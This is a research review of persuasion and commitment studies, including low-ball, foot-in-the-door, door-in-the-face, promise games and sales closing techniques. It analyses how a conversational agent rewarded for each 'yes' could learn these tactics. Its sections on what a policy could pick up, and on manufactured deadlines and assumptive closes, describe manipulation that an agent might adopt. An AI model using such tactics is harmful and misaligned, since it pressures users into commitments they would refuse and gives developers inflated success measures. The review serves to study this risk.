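Hiding a drawback until people agree doesn't necessarily lead them to break their promises. If a developer had rewarded an agent for each yes, the low-ball would have produced 56 rewards per hundred students, compared with 31 for stating the hour first. Rewarding attendance would have given the low-ball a proportionally larger advantage, 53 to 24. So rewarding attendance would not have protected these students, because roughly 29 in every 100 got up for a session that they would have turned down or missed if they had heard the hour first.

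Foot-in-the-door uses two separate requests, while low-balling changes the terms of one. The women in the foot-in-the-door experiment had finished answering the soap questions before anyone mentioned a home visit, which was a new favor. The students in the low-ball experiment agreed to a single request, and its terms then got worse. Low-balling therefore depends on withholding a fact that would have affected the first answer, whereas foot-in-the-door does not require concealing anything about either request.

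Cialdini and colleagues' other two experiments gave similar results, 60% against 20% with ten people per group, and 60% against 31% with 48. Burger and Caputo (2015) combined these with 16 other published comparisons in *The low-ball compliance procedure*. They found that 53.7% of people complied after a low-ball, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full terms at the start, an odds ratio of 2.41. They added up the counts across studies, which can mislead when studies differ a lot in size and in how willing people are. Comparing each low-ball group only with its own control group gives an odds ratio of about 2.8, so adding up the counts did not inflate the result. A more serious worry is that they searched only English-language journals, and experiments that worked are more likely to be published.

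The low-ball works less well when the cost rises a lot. In one of the studies that Burger and Caputo reviewed, Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked people to give $2 to the American Cancer Society. When they asked for the full amount at once, 26.3% gave it. When they asked for $1.50 and then another 50 cents, 40.5% did. The rate was only 18.9% when they first asked for $1, and 10.8% when they first asked for 50 cents. Each group had fewer than 40 people, but the pattern matches the rest of the literature. All four published comparisons in which low-balling failed to raise compliance used a large increase. Burger and Caputo suggest that people may feel tricked, or may judge the new price against the old one.

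The 50-cent opening presumably gets the most people to agree to something, so rewarding an agent at the first yes would favor that opening, even though it did worst at raising the $2.

### Why an earlier yes might matter

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these effects, and the explanations predict that different changes to the experiment should make the effect disappear.

| Explanation | What happens after the first yes | What should weaken or remove the effect |
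|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | The person concludes that they are helpful or care about the cause | Paying them for the first favor |
| Wish for consistency | The person dislikes contradicting their earlier conduct | Testing people who don't mind being inconsistent |
| Cognitive dissonance | The person feels discomfort when their conduct and attitudes conflict, and resolves it | Giving them no choice about the first request |
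| Obligation to the asker | The person feels they owe this particular requester something | Having somebody else make the next request |

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do, much as an outsider would. Someone who answers a stranger's questions for free may decide that she must be a helpful person, whereas someone who is paid can attribute her answers to the money. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) tested this by asking people to take part in a five-minute telephone discussion about pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who had helped for free, 64% agreed, compared with 45% of people who got only the second call and 33% of the paid group.

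Seymour Uranowitz got a similar result in 1975 when he measured an action. He asked women in supermarkets to watch his shopping bag while he looked for something he had lost. The women then saw a parcel fall from another stranger's bag. When he had been looking for a dollar bill, 80% told the stranger about the parcel. When he had been looking for his wallet, an obvious reason to help anyone, 45% did. Among women he had not asked for help, 35% did.

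The theory also implies that people should learn something about themselves from refusing a request. In *To comply or not comply*, a 1975 field experiment, Snyder and Cunningham asked some people to answer 8 questions by phone, which nearly everyone accepts, and others to answer 50, which nearly everyone refuses. Someone from a different organization then asked them to answer 30. Compared with a control group, people who had accepted the small survey were more willing to answer the 30 questions, and those who had refused the large one were less willing.

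But other findings fit self-perception theory poorly. If people learn about themselves from their conduct, a bigger first favor should have a bigger effect, but *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis by Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, found no such relationship. James Dillard later ran a field experiment that varied the size of the first favor and whether people carried it out or only agreed to it, and then measured their attitudes. In *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* (1990), he concluded that people may draw some inference about themselves, but that the strict version of the theory is doubtful. Robert Rittle had proposed a more modest idea in 1981, that a pleasant experience of helping makes helping seem less risky. In his experiment, people who had just helped a child with a vending machine rated themselves about as altruistic as other participants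 rated themselves, but were less inclined to think that helping strangers leads to trouble.

A wish for consistency also accounts for differences between people. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* reports two experiments with 280 students in total, grouped by how much they valued being consistent. Reminding students of their earlier help made those who valued consistency highly more likely to help again. In the second experiment, the same reminder made students who cared little about consistency less likely to help. An average across both groups could be near zero even though the reminder affected each group.

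Cognitive dissonance has the weakest support here. Cialdini and colleagues rejected it as an explanation for the low-ball, preferring the idea that agreeing to do something commits people to the action itself. The low-ball worked only when people had freely chosen to accept the first request, as dissonance theory predicts, but Burger and Caputo point out that a sense of obligation would produce the same pattern. A recent replication casts doubt on a standard demonstration of dissonance. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays. Some argued against their own views, either with a clear choice about whether to write or with little choice. The theory predicts that choice increases attitude change, but it made no significant difference. Writing against one's own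 view did shift attitudes compared with writing a neutral essay.

The remaining explanation, obligation to the requester, seems to account for much of the low-ball effect but can't fully explain foot-in-the-door. Burger and Petty found in two studies that the low-ball effect shrank or vanished when a different person announced the less favorable terms. They also found that people who had agreed to a favor but had no chance to do it became more willing to help the same requester with something else, as if they still felt obligated. The billboard experiment shows that foot-in-the-door can work even when a different person makes the second request.

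Suppose an agent gets a patient to agree to a procedure, and a receptionist calls later to explain the fee. If people keep to an agreement because they feel obliged to whoever asked, the patient will feel freer to back out with the receptionist than with the agent. The clinic would see a broken commitment, but the patient might be better off.

### Saying it aloud and writing it down

People may be more likely to stick to a yes when somebody has heard it. Burger and Cornelius tested this in 2003 by interrupting people before they could answer the first, less demanding request. Many of them had presumably already decided to agree, but they were less likely to accept the more demanding version than people who had said yes aloud. A person who has only thought yes can decline without looking stingy or insincere, which suggests that part of the effect is a concern for appearances. But saying yes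 aloud might also strengthen the commitment itself, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

People also stick to answers that nobody else will see. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard had students judge the lengths of lines while the rest of a group gave wrong answers (*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*). Some students first wrote down their own judgment, on a sheet to hand in, on a sheet to throw away, or on a pad that they then erased. These students followed the group less often than those who had written nothing, even when they expected to throw the sheet away. The effect was weaker for students who erased their answers.

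Deutsch and Gerard studied judgments about lines, which a person can defend without doing anything further, whereas keeping a promise to attend a clinic takes a morning. Their experiment supports the idea that a recorded answer becomes harder to change, but provides little evidence about whether people will give up time or effort to honor one. A typed "yes, I'll come" in a chat window is written and visible to the requester, and both could make it harder to take back, provided people care how they appear to a program.

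### How large the effects are

Freedman and Fraser's results were unusually strong. In the soap experiment, the difference between 53% and 22% is based on only 72 women, and its margin of uncertainty extends from about 9 to 52 points. Later estimates are closer to the low end of that range. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports a foot-in-the-door correlation of 0.17 "even under optimal conditions", which means 17 more people per hundred comply when the compliance rate is about half. The low-ball correlation in Burger and Caputo's review was somewhat higher, at 0.21.

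Beaman and colleagues reviewed the foot-in-the-door literature in 1983 and found that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or one in the wrong direction. Fern, Monroe and Avila found in 1986 that the tactic could work whether one person or two made the requests, and that the time between requests mattered little. Jerry Burger's 1999 review argues that some of the inconsistency arises because several processes operate at once and can work against each other. For example, doing a first favor may make someone feel helpful, while an immediate second request from the same person may make them feel used.

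The reviews agree that paying people for the first favor weakens or removes the effect. Dillard and colleagues also found that foot-in-the-door needs a *prosocial* request, one that helps others, such as giving to charity. In *More Evidence on Interpersonal Yielding*, Reingen and Kernan (1979) tested the technique with a commercial request for information and measured whether people actually complied. People who got a small request first did not comply at a significantly different rate from people who got only the main request. Results from charity experiments therefore may not carry over to an agent that sells software subscriptions.

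Direct replications have had mixed results. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports repeating the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. By 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to comply in general. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to what an agent could achieve today. The effect may still exist, since these experiments could have missed a small one, and people may have grown warier of unknown callers in particular.

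### When the final measure is an action

A related tactic, the *door-in-the-face*, gives the clearest comparison between what people agree to do and what they do. The requester first asks for something so large that people refuse, then makes the smaller request that was the aim all along. Cialdini and colleagues introduced it in 1975 by asking students to volunteer with young offenders for two years and, after they refused, to take a group of them to the zoo for an afternoon. The researchers explained that people treat the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return.

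Researchers repeated this experiment 45 years later with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, written for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports almost the same pattern as the original. The door-in-the-face has therefore held up better than foot-in-the-door as a way of getting people to say yes.

A persuasion strategy can increase agreement without clearly increasing action. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Feeley, Anker and Aloe, separated results that recorded agreement from those that recorded behavior. The strategy's correlation with agreement was 0.126 across 78 results, which was statistically significant, while its correlation with behavior was 0.052 across 39 results, which was not. If about half of people comply, these correlations correspond to roughly 13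 more people per hundred agreeing and 5 more acting.

The University at Buffalo, where Feeley worked, announced this as evidence that the tactic gets people to agree to donate but not to follow through. The figures don't quite establish that, because the results for agreement and behavior may come from different studies with different requests. Acting usually takes more effort than agreeing, so any tactic might look weaker when behavior is measured. An effect of 0.052 could also be small but real. Still, someone who measured only agreement would probably overestimate how much the door-in-the-face changes what people do.

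Foot-in-the-door has a better record with actions than Freedman and Fraser's design might suggest. Pliner and colleagues (1974) asked residents of a small town to wear a sticker about caring for people with cancer, and all of them agreed. When collectors asked for donations the next day, those residents were more generous than others. Schwarzwald, Bizman and Raz (1983) asked people to sign a petition supporting a social club for disabled people, and found two weeks later that signers were more willing to give money. However, Reingen and Kernan failed to produce the effect with a commercial request.

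In these donation experiments, people could give money on the spot, so they acted almost immediately after the final request. A charity can use the results to decide whether to ask for a signature before asking for cash. They are much less useful for predicting whether someone who tells an agent on Monday that they will donate on Friday will do so. The low-ball experiment with the early start is a rare case where researchers recorded the agreement and then waited to see whether people kept it. Most of these compliance studies didn't test this, but [promise-keeping research] does.

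### What a policy could pick up

An agent can learn these tactics without a developer teaching them, because several are just ordinary moves in a particular order. DialogXpert's agent, for example, can already propose a small sum and suggest giving a bit more. If it tries both orders and gets more agreement from one, it will come to prefer that order.

Low-balling could arise from two honest and individually harmless moves, asking for agreement and stating the price, if an agent learns that asking first works better. A rule that the agent must state the price before asking for agreement would catch this, but a rule against false statements wouldn't, because everything the agent says may be true.

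An agent could also learn which people to remind of what they said earlier. The consistency experiments suggest that a reminder such as "You said you care about children" may encourage one donor and irritate another. A policy that responds to the conversation so far could pick up signs of how a person is likely to react, such as their answer to an earlier reminder, without representing anything like a preference for consistency.

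How quickly an agent learns the door-in-the-face tactic depends on whether developers count agreements or actions. If the published figures for the tactic are accurate and about half of people comply, an 80% chance of detecting its effect on agreement would require about 250 conversations with the tactic and 250 without it. Detecting its effect on behavior would require about 1,450 of each. An agent trained on agreement could therefore adopt the tactic long before anyone had enough data to tell whether it helps people act.

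An agent will not learn to use some versions of these effects. The billboard experiment left two weeks between requests, and most training procedures score each conversation separately, so an agent's first request would earn no credit for agreement to the second. Within a single conversation, an agent makes its requests in quick succession, and Burger thought foot-in-the-door might backfire under those conditions. Door-in-the-face suits a single conversation much better, because Dillard and colleagues' meta-analysis found that it works only when the second request follows soon after the first. It is also the tactic with the clearest sign of raising agreement more than action.

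## Experiments on whether people keep promises they were asked to make

Economists study promises with games in which people earn more by breaking their word and face no penalty for it. Many people keep their promises anyway, which suggests that making a promise can help cause the action. In the best-known games, however, people decided for themselves whether to promise. Asking people for a promise leads more of them to make one, but it is much less clear that it gets more of them to do what they promised.

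### A game in which breaking a promise pays

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired students anonymously. The first player could stay out, and each got $5, or let the second player choose. The second player could then keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid the first player $12 unless it came up 1. A first player who got nothing couldn't tell whether the partner had been selfish or the roll had been unlucky.

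In some sessions, the second player could write a message before either of them chose. About half wrote a promise to roll, and 79% of those promisers did roll, compared with 33% of the players who wrote something else or nothing. Some of that gap is probably sorting, because people who plan to roll have more reason to say so. A fairer comparison includes everyone. In the sessions with messages 57% of second players rolled, and in the sessions without them 34% did. Sorting can't explain that increase, since letting people write doesn't change who is in the room. (These figures combine two versions of the game, in which staying out paid each player $5 or $7.)

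Charness and Dufwenberg also ran sessions in which only the first player could write. In these sessions, 39% of second players rolled, compared with 44% in the matching sessions without messages. So receiving a message, which could include a request, did not increase cooperation when the second player could not reply.

The students might have kept their promises because they wanted to look good to the researchers. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind replication designed to remove that motive. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the original experiment.

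### Guilt or the promise itself

Charness and Dufwenberg think people keep promises because they feel guilty about disappointing others. Let $\tau$ be the second player's estimate of how likely the first player thinks a roll is. A first player who goes in then expects to earn $10\tau$ dollars on average, and gets nothing if the second player keeps the $14. If $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the second player is to guilt, they roll when

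$$14-10\gamma\tau<10, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \gamma\tau>0.4.$$

In this theory, a promise works by raising $\tau$. As the theory predicts, players who rolled thought their partners expected more of them. In the $5 version with messages from the second player, the average guess was 73% among players who rolled and 45% among those who kept the money.

But people who intend to roll may assume that others expect it, in which case their intention produces their guess about what others expect. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) reports an experiment designed to separate other people's expectations from the promise itself. Pairs of students in Jena, Germany, exchanged short typed messages, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. A computer then picked one of each pair to choose between keeping €14 and rolling the die. In half of the pairs, it also gave the chooser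 a new partner, who had been chatting with someone else. The chooser knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation. The new partner didn't know about the switch, and so had the same reason to expect a roll as before.

Choosers who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time for the partner they had promised, but only 54% of the time for a new partner who had received the same promise from someone else. They thought both kinds of partner were about equally hopeful, so expectations can't be the whole explanation. The promisers weren't just kinder people either, since choosers with a new partner who was expecting a roll rolled 54% of the time whether or not they had made a promise earlier. Making a promise seems to have changed only how people treated the person they made it to.

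Charness and Dufwenberg later accepted that both guilt and a dislike of lying probably help explain why people keep promises. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation*, identify three motives, including a sense of duty that doesn't depend on what the other person expects.

If people keep promises because they feel bound to whoever received them, those who say yes to a charity's chatbot may feel bound only if they think they have made a promise to the charity or the chatbot. If people keep promises mainly because they dislike disappointing others, the agent could strengthen their commitment by mentioning who is counting on it. This reminder might be useful information or emotional pressure, depending on whether it is true and how often the agent repeats it.

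### How much of the work the promise does

Two experiments cast doubt on whether promising matters as much as Vanberg's result implies. In *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2016), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters ran a game similar to Vanberg's in which some of the second players' messages never reached the first player. Promisers still cooperated more than non-promisers, which is consistent with people feeling bound by their promises. But when Ismayilov and Potters let second players write messages but not promises, average cooperation did not fall. They concluded that promises don't make people trustworthy and that cooperative people are just more likely to send them.

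In the other experiment, the only message second players could send was a pre-written promise. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, an early version of their 2010 paper *Bare Promises*, gave each second player a blank sheet of paper and one printed with "I promise to choose Roll". The player put one of them in an envelope for the first player. Of the second players, 85% sent the printed promise, whereas only 57% had written a promise when they could write whatever they liked. Players kept 61% of the 41 printed promises and 75% of the 24 in their own words, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few promises.

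First players gave the printed promise little weight. After receiving one, 56% went in, about the same as when nobody could send a message, compared with 92% after a promise in the partner's own words. If a reward counted every yes equally, an agent would receive as much for a patient who taps a button marked "I'll be there" as for one who explains how they will get to the clinic.

Any friendly communication may create some obligation, with a promise being only one way to express it, which would reconcile these results. Vanberg's data are some evidence against this, because choosers who had chatted with their partner without promising anything rolled only 52% of the time. But these choosers had decided not to promise, so they may have felt differently about their partner than the others did.

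*Promises on the go*, a field study of 406 students at a German cafeteria, also suggests that the promise itself affects behavior. In the first of its two experiments, 63% kept a promise to pay back at least half of the €4 they had received, although breaking it carried no foreseeable penalty. In a control group that made no promise and simply chose whether to return money, 22% did. In the second experiment, 54% kept a promise to stamp and mail a postcard. A promise can therefore have a large effect on a small task, but more than a third of the promisers in each experiment broke theirs.

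### Promises on request

A Dutch television show allows a direct comparison of volunteered and elicited promises. Two finalists each chose secretly whether to share a pot of money or grab it. If both shared, they split it; if only one grabbed, that player took it all; if both grabbed, neither got anything. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2006), in *A Public Dilemma*, analyzed all 69 episodes, in which the median pot was €1,683. Before choosing, each finalist made a short speech, and many promised to share. The host sometimes asked a finalist outright whether they would share.

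| What the finalist said | Players | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered a promise | 45 | 73% |
| Promised when the host asked | 19 | 26% |
| Made no promise | 74 | 28% |

These figures come from Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (The paper prints the counts of 45 and 19 in reverse, but only the order used here fits its overall sharing rate of 43%.) In *Promises and cooperation* (2010), the same researchers report somewhat more volunteers, 40% of players, and a lead of 50 percentage points over everyone else. They suggest that people dislike volunteering a lie but may not mind telling one when they feel cornered.

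With only 19 elicited promises, the 26% figure is imprecise, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between it and 73%. The more serious problem is that the host typically asked players who had not volunteered a promise, and so was mostly asking people who were already less likely to share. Almost all of them said yes in terms that sounded like the volunteers' promises, but then behaved like the players who had promised nothing.

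Viewers of the show underestimated how strongly a volunteered promise predicted sharing. Belot and colleagues showed episodes to 169 people, who estimated each finalist's chance of sharing before and after the speeches. A volunteered promise raised their estimates by only about 5 points compared with no promise, although the real difference was about 45. The viewers were better at judging players who answered the host's question. Their estimates rose by 10 points for those who then shared and fell by 4 for those who then grabbed, possibly because the surprise question made lies easier to spot. However, only about five of these players shared, which is too few to show that viewers can generally tell who will.

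Ismayilov and Potters (2017), in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, made the comparison in the laboratory, using the game with the die. In most sessions, the first player could write to the second before getting a reply. Of these first players, 73% asked for a promise or asked their partner to roll, and 95% of the partners they asked made a promise. In control sessions, only the second player could write, and 70% of second players made a promise. Second players kept 50% of the elicited promises and 57% of the promises in the control sessions, a difference that was not significant.

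This result may be compatible with the television results, even though people kept elicited promises about as often as volunteered ones, because many of the people who promised on request would have promised anyway. Per hundred people, the request added about 25 promises and 8 kept promises. If it had no effect on the people who would have promised unasked, only about 30% of the extra promises were kept. That is close to the 33% of non-promisers who rolled in the control sessions, and it resembles the behavior of the finalists who promised only when the host asked. The estimate is rough, because there were just nine non-promisers in the control sessions, but it suggests that the two studies agree. People who promise only because someone asks seem to act much as they would have without promising.

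The next table compares these results with those for the printed promise. In both studies, promises became easier to get, but the total number of people who cooperated did not rise.

| How the promise came about | Promised | Keep rate | Promised and cooperated, per 100 people | Cooperated, per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own words (Charness and Dufwenberg) | 57% | 75% | 43 | 67 |
| Printed sheet (Charness and Dufwenberg) | 85% | 61% | 52 | 58 |
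| Nobody could ask (Ismayilov and Potters) | 70% | 57% | 40 | 50 |
| First player asked (Ismayilov and Potters) | 95% | 50% | 48 | 49 |

The fourth column, kept commitments per person approached, rises in both comparisons because people who would have cooperated without promising now make a promise first. A developer who used only that measure would credit an agent with actions people would have taken anyway. To see whether asking helps, the developer also needs the last column, which counts everyone who acts, whether or not they made a commitment.

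The experiments don't rule out that asking helps. Ismayilov and Potters had enough people to reliably detect a rise in cooperation from 50% to 80%, but they could easily have missed a rise of 10 percentage points. They also point out that when first players could have made a request but didn't, 30% of their partners rolled, compared with 49% of partners who received a request. Perhaps those partners took the silence as a sign of distrust. The difference was not statistically significant, though, and first players who kept quiet may have discouraged their partners in other ways.

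Asking for a promise made first players more likely to believe it. They chose to trust the other player after 86% of the promises they had requested, compared with 67% of the promises in the control sessions, though the requested promises were no more reliable. Part of the difference is probably due to trusting people being more inclined to ask. A business could be overconfident in the same way when a customer answers yes to its question.

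### Pledges and intentions

In these games people usually act within minutes of promising. Charities often have to wait much longer, and donors can change their minds in the meantime. In *The Pledging Puzzle*, James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia (2021) asked why charities use pledges that donors can revoke and often do. In their experiment, different kinds of donors made different choices when offered the option to pledge, so the charity could learn something about why each was giving. Thanking donors who pledged then significantly reduced the number who went back on it. Pledges can therefore be useful even when donors often break them, provided the charity acts on what it learns.

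People also fail to act on sincere intentions. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions, and checked how much their behavior changed. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36. Intentions had less effect when people had little control over the behavior or when it was the kind they did out of habit. In a 2016 review, *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb estimated that people carry out their intentions about half the time.

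These experiments give the strongest reason to think that persuading someone can change what they do, because the researchers compared treated people with a control group. They are also a best case for an agent that collects commitments, because Webb and Sheeran selected studies in which intentions had changed, whereas an agent can get a yes from someone whose intention hasn't changed. Even someone who says yes sincerely may not follow through if they forget, can't afford it or have no way to get there.

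### Change talk in counseling

*Motivational interviewing* is a counseling method that draws out a client's own reasons for making a change, such as drinking less or stopping drug use. Practitioners call statements in favor of change *change talk* and statements in favor of carrying on as before *sustain talk*. The method offers decades of experience with whether getting someone to talk about changing helps them change, a question that matters for conversational agents.

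Paul Amrhein and colleagues (2003), in *Client Commitment Language During Motivational Interviewing Predicts Drug Use Outcomes*, coded recordings of sessions with 84 drug users. They rated how strongly clients committed, so that "I will" counted for more than "I'll try". Stronger commitment, especially towards the end of the session, predicted more days without drugs afterwards, but the number of commitments did not. Statements about wanting, needing or being able to change predicted stronger commitment, but didn't predict drug use directly.

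This partly supports rewarding commitments, since what people said helped predict what they later did. But the strength of the commitment and how it changed over the conversation were what predicted behavior. An agent that earns a point for each yes is rewarded for the number of commitments, which didn't predict drug use.

The sessions also accidentally tested the effect of pressing for a commitment too soon. They came from a randomized trial in which motivational interviewing had failed to reduce drug use. The trial's manual told counselors to complete a plan for change by the end of the session, whether or not the client was ready. Some clients' commitment weakened when the counselor turned to the plan. In *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009), William Miller, who developed the method, and Gary Rose thought the manual might have been to blame. Their explanation came after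 the fact, and those clients may have been less likely to change whatever the counselor did. However, it matches the method's standard advice to leave planning until the client shows signs of being ready.

Later reviews found a weaker link between talk and change. Molly Magill and colleagues (2014), in *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing*, combined results from 12 studies. Counselors who used the recommended techniques heard more change talk (correlation 0.26), but the amount of change talk barely correlated with clients' later outcomes (0.06, not statistically significant). Sustain talk, in which clients express reluctance to change, did predict worse outcomes (−0.24).

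An agent that learns to talk people out of voicing objections would therefore remove the more informative part of the conversation. To predict whether customers will follow through, a developer should probably record a customer's "I'm not sure I can afford it" as well as the later "OK, fine".

These correlations don't show whether talking about change causes it, because clients who are already determined to quit tend to say so. In *Chasing Change Talk* (2010), Lisa Glynn and Theresa Moyers had counselors switch back and forth within a session between trying to draw out change talk and simply exploring the client's drinking. Trying to draw out change talk increased it, but testing whether the additional talk changes behavior would require randomizing clients to more or less of it and following them afterwards.

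### When everyone says yes

A volunteered yes predicts action partly because of who offers it. Let $s$ be the share of people who are going to act, $a$ the chance that such a person says yes, and $d$ the chance that someone who isn't going to act says yes. If saying yes doesn't change what anybody does, the keep rate is

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a+(1-s)\,d}.$$

On the television show, 43% of players shared. About 56% of the sharers had volunteered a promise, compared with 15% of the grabbers, so the formula gives a keep rate of 73% for volunteered promises. Suppose instead that the host had asked every player for a promise at the start, and all of them had said yes but then played the same way. Then $a$ and $d$ would both equal 1, and the keep rate would fall to 43%, the percentage of players who shared. The number of promises would have tripled, from 45 to 138, and the number kept would have risen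 from 33 to 59.

The result of the formula depends mainly on whether people who won't act feel able to say no. A question that makes refusal awkward raises $d$ much more than $a$, because most of the people who intend to act would have agreed to a gentler question. An agent can cause this without deceiving anyone, as the host of the show did just by asking a direct question in front of an audience.

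Some people under pressure hedge to avoid telling a plain lie. *Malleable Lies*, a study of another high-stakes game show, examined statements that players could later claim were true. Contestants who made their statements conditional or only implied that they would cooperate were less likely to cooperate. Scoring only explicit commitments would exclude such statements. But the finalists who answered the host also made explicit promises, so this scoring helps only when people are free not to promise.

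Vanberg's experiment and the cafeteria experiment both suggest that a promise can move people to act, so it is too pessimistic to assume in general that saying yes changes nothing. If a promise also moves people who wouldn't have volunteered, asking them is worthwhile. But developers can't infer that benefit from the fact that volunteers usually keep their promises. A clinic might find that 90% of patients who ring up for an appointment attend, and then have its agent start calling patients who haven't been in touch. If those patients say yes mainly to end the call, the 90% figure is almost useless for predicting how many of them will come.

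## How salespeople obtain commitments and how firms and laws check them

Many salespeople earn commission when a customer agrees to buy, which gives them much the same incentive as an agent rewarded for each yes. Sales trainers teach them set ways of asking for that agreement, called *closing techniques*. Employers and governments have had decades to see how commissions and targets affect salespeople's conduct, and they have tried several ways to make sure that a customer who says yes has really decided.

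### Five ways to ask for a yes

A *trial close* asks the customer for a conditional decision before they have made a real one. Two minutes into a visit, a kitchen salesperson might ask, "If we could fit it before Christmas, would you go ahead?" A no does little damage because it can be taken as an answer about Christmas, and the seller can try again later with a different condition. Theory predicts this early, frequent asking, and some sales writers recommend it. Shortform's *How To Close a Sale* cites advice to ask at least five times before giving up. It also cites P. Lund, who told sellers to ask as often as possible, even when the buyer is nowhere near agreeing.

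In an *assumptive close*, the seller acts as if the customer has already agreed to buy, saying, for example, "I'll book the fitters for the ninth. Is the side door the best way in?" The customer has to interrupt to refuse, and answering the question about the door seems to accept the purchase. Summarist's *Obtaining Commitment* lists a variant in which the seller starts filling in the order form early. An agent that learned this tactic would make it awkward for users to back out, and would be rewarded for replies that don't express agreement.

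The *alternative close* offers a choice between two purchases, such as asking a kitchen customer, "Would you like the oak or the white?" The customer can still buy neither, but has to bring that up. If the customer replies "the white, I suppose", scoring software that looks for a chosen product will record a sale. This is the predicted problem of weak replies counting as a yes. The same question is harmless if the customer has already decided to buy a kitchen, so an evaluator can't judge it without reading the earlier conversation.

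Sellers also ask a series of questions that are easy to say yes to before they ask for the order. They ask, "You'd want something that's easy to clean, wouldn't you?" and "You'd rather not pay for repairs every year?", and then, "So shall we get it ordered?" The first questions illustrate the predicted drift towards small, vague requests that almost anyone will accept. The tactic resembles foot-in-the-door, but research on that technique gives it only weak support, because the customer hasn't done the seller a favor and agreement alone had little clear effect in Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment.

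The last tactic, the manufactured deadline, is the only one of the five that requires the seller to say something false. The seller invents a time limit or a shortage and asks for an answer before it runs out: "I can only hold this price until six tonight." This is the most direct route to a premature commitment because the customer loses the chance to compare prices or talk to anyone at home. It illustrates the predicted habit of getting agreement before the customer learns something that might prevent it. A real deadline is useful information, but the only way to tell it from an invented one is to check whether the price rises when the deadline passes.

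### Closing techniques in real sales calls

The best-known research on closing comes from Neil Rackham and his firm, Huthwaite. *SPIN-Selling* draws on his team's 12-year study of more than 35,000 sales calls by 10,000 salespeople in 23 countries. Rackham recalls in the chapter *Obtaining Commitment* that he asked writers, trainers and sales managers where to look before he started, and they generally told him to begin with closing. His team concluded that success in large sales depended most on an earlier stage of the call, when the seller asks about the customer's situation and problems.

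Shortform reports that Huthwaite found no connection between how many times a seller tried to close and whether the customer made a commitment. Rackham says closing techniques worked in small sales but failed in larger ones. Advisorpedia's *How to SPIN Your Sales Into Success* adds that sellers without training in closing closed more successfully and had more satisfied customers.

The difference probably arises because people buy cheap things on the spot, while a company choosing machinery may take months. Its buyer has time to resent the pressure and has to persuade colleagues who never felt it. A $2 donation is a small sale, so closing techniques may well work for an agent that asks for one.

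Sales calls for large purchases rarely end with an order, so Rackham needed another sign that a call had gone well. He looked for what he called an *advance*, a step that moves the customer towards a decision. Shortform's examples are agreeing to another meeting and providing access to a decision-maker. Rackham distinguished this from a *continuation*, in which the conversation ends pleasantly but the customer hasn't agreed to any specific action, as in "Really interesting, let's talk again some time."

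Software that scored the customer's enthusiasm might rate the continuation higher than the advance. An advance is a better signal because it requires the customer to give something up, such as an hour of a colleague's time, which people are less likely to offer just to be polite. Developers who have to reward an early event could use the same test. It would sometimes fail, since people also agree to meetings to get off the phone.

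The finding about the number of closes is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because observers can't separate the effect of asking again from the reluctance that led the seller to ask again. Suppose every seller asked until the customer said yes or had refused five times. Then every call with fewer than five requests would be a success and every failure would have exactly five, even if each extra request had won over some customers.

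The calls weren't a random sample either. In the interview *Neil Rackham explains the extensive research behind SPIN Selling* (2026), Rackham says the team observed so many calls by running productivity projects with companies. Those companies had presumably chosen to work with Huthwaite, which also sells training based on the results. A commitment at the end of a call is also only a stated one, so the research doesn't show how many buyers later kept theirs.

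### Deals that close when the commission is highest

Rackham's work describes what salespeople do but not how their pay affects it. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading business software supplier that paid an accelerating commission, with a rate that rose as a salesperson sold more. According to The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), the data covered 412 salespeople over seven years, and deals averaged around $350,000 with an average discount of over 30%.

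Such a scheme distorts prices. Suppose the commission is 5% on the first $1 million of sales each quarter and 15% on anything above that. A salesperson who has already passed $1 million would earn $52,500 on a $350,000 deal that closes now, but only $17,500 if it closes early next quarter. If the salesperson offers the customer another 10% off to sign now, the price falls to $315,000 and the commission to $47,250, which is still $29,750 more than waiting would earn. The employer loses $35,000 of revenue and also pays the extra commission.

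Larkin found that salespeople regularly agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close deals, and the resulting mispricing cost their company 6–8% of its revenue.

This case shows how precisely people respond to the timing of a reward. It isn't a case of customers saying yes and failing to follow through, because the buyers signed real contracts and got a discount. It also explains why a deadline that sounds invented, such as "This price is only good until Friday," may be true: the salesperson's quarter may end on Friday.

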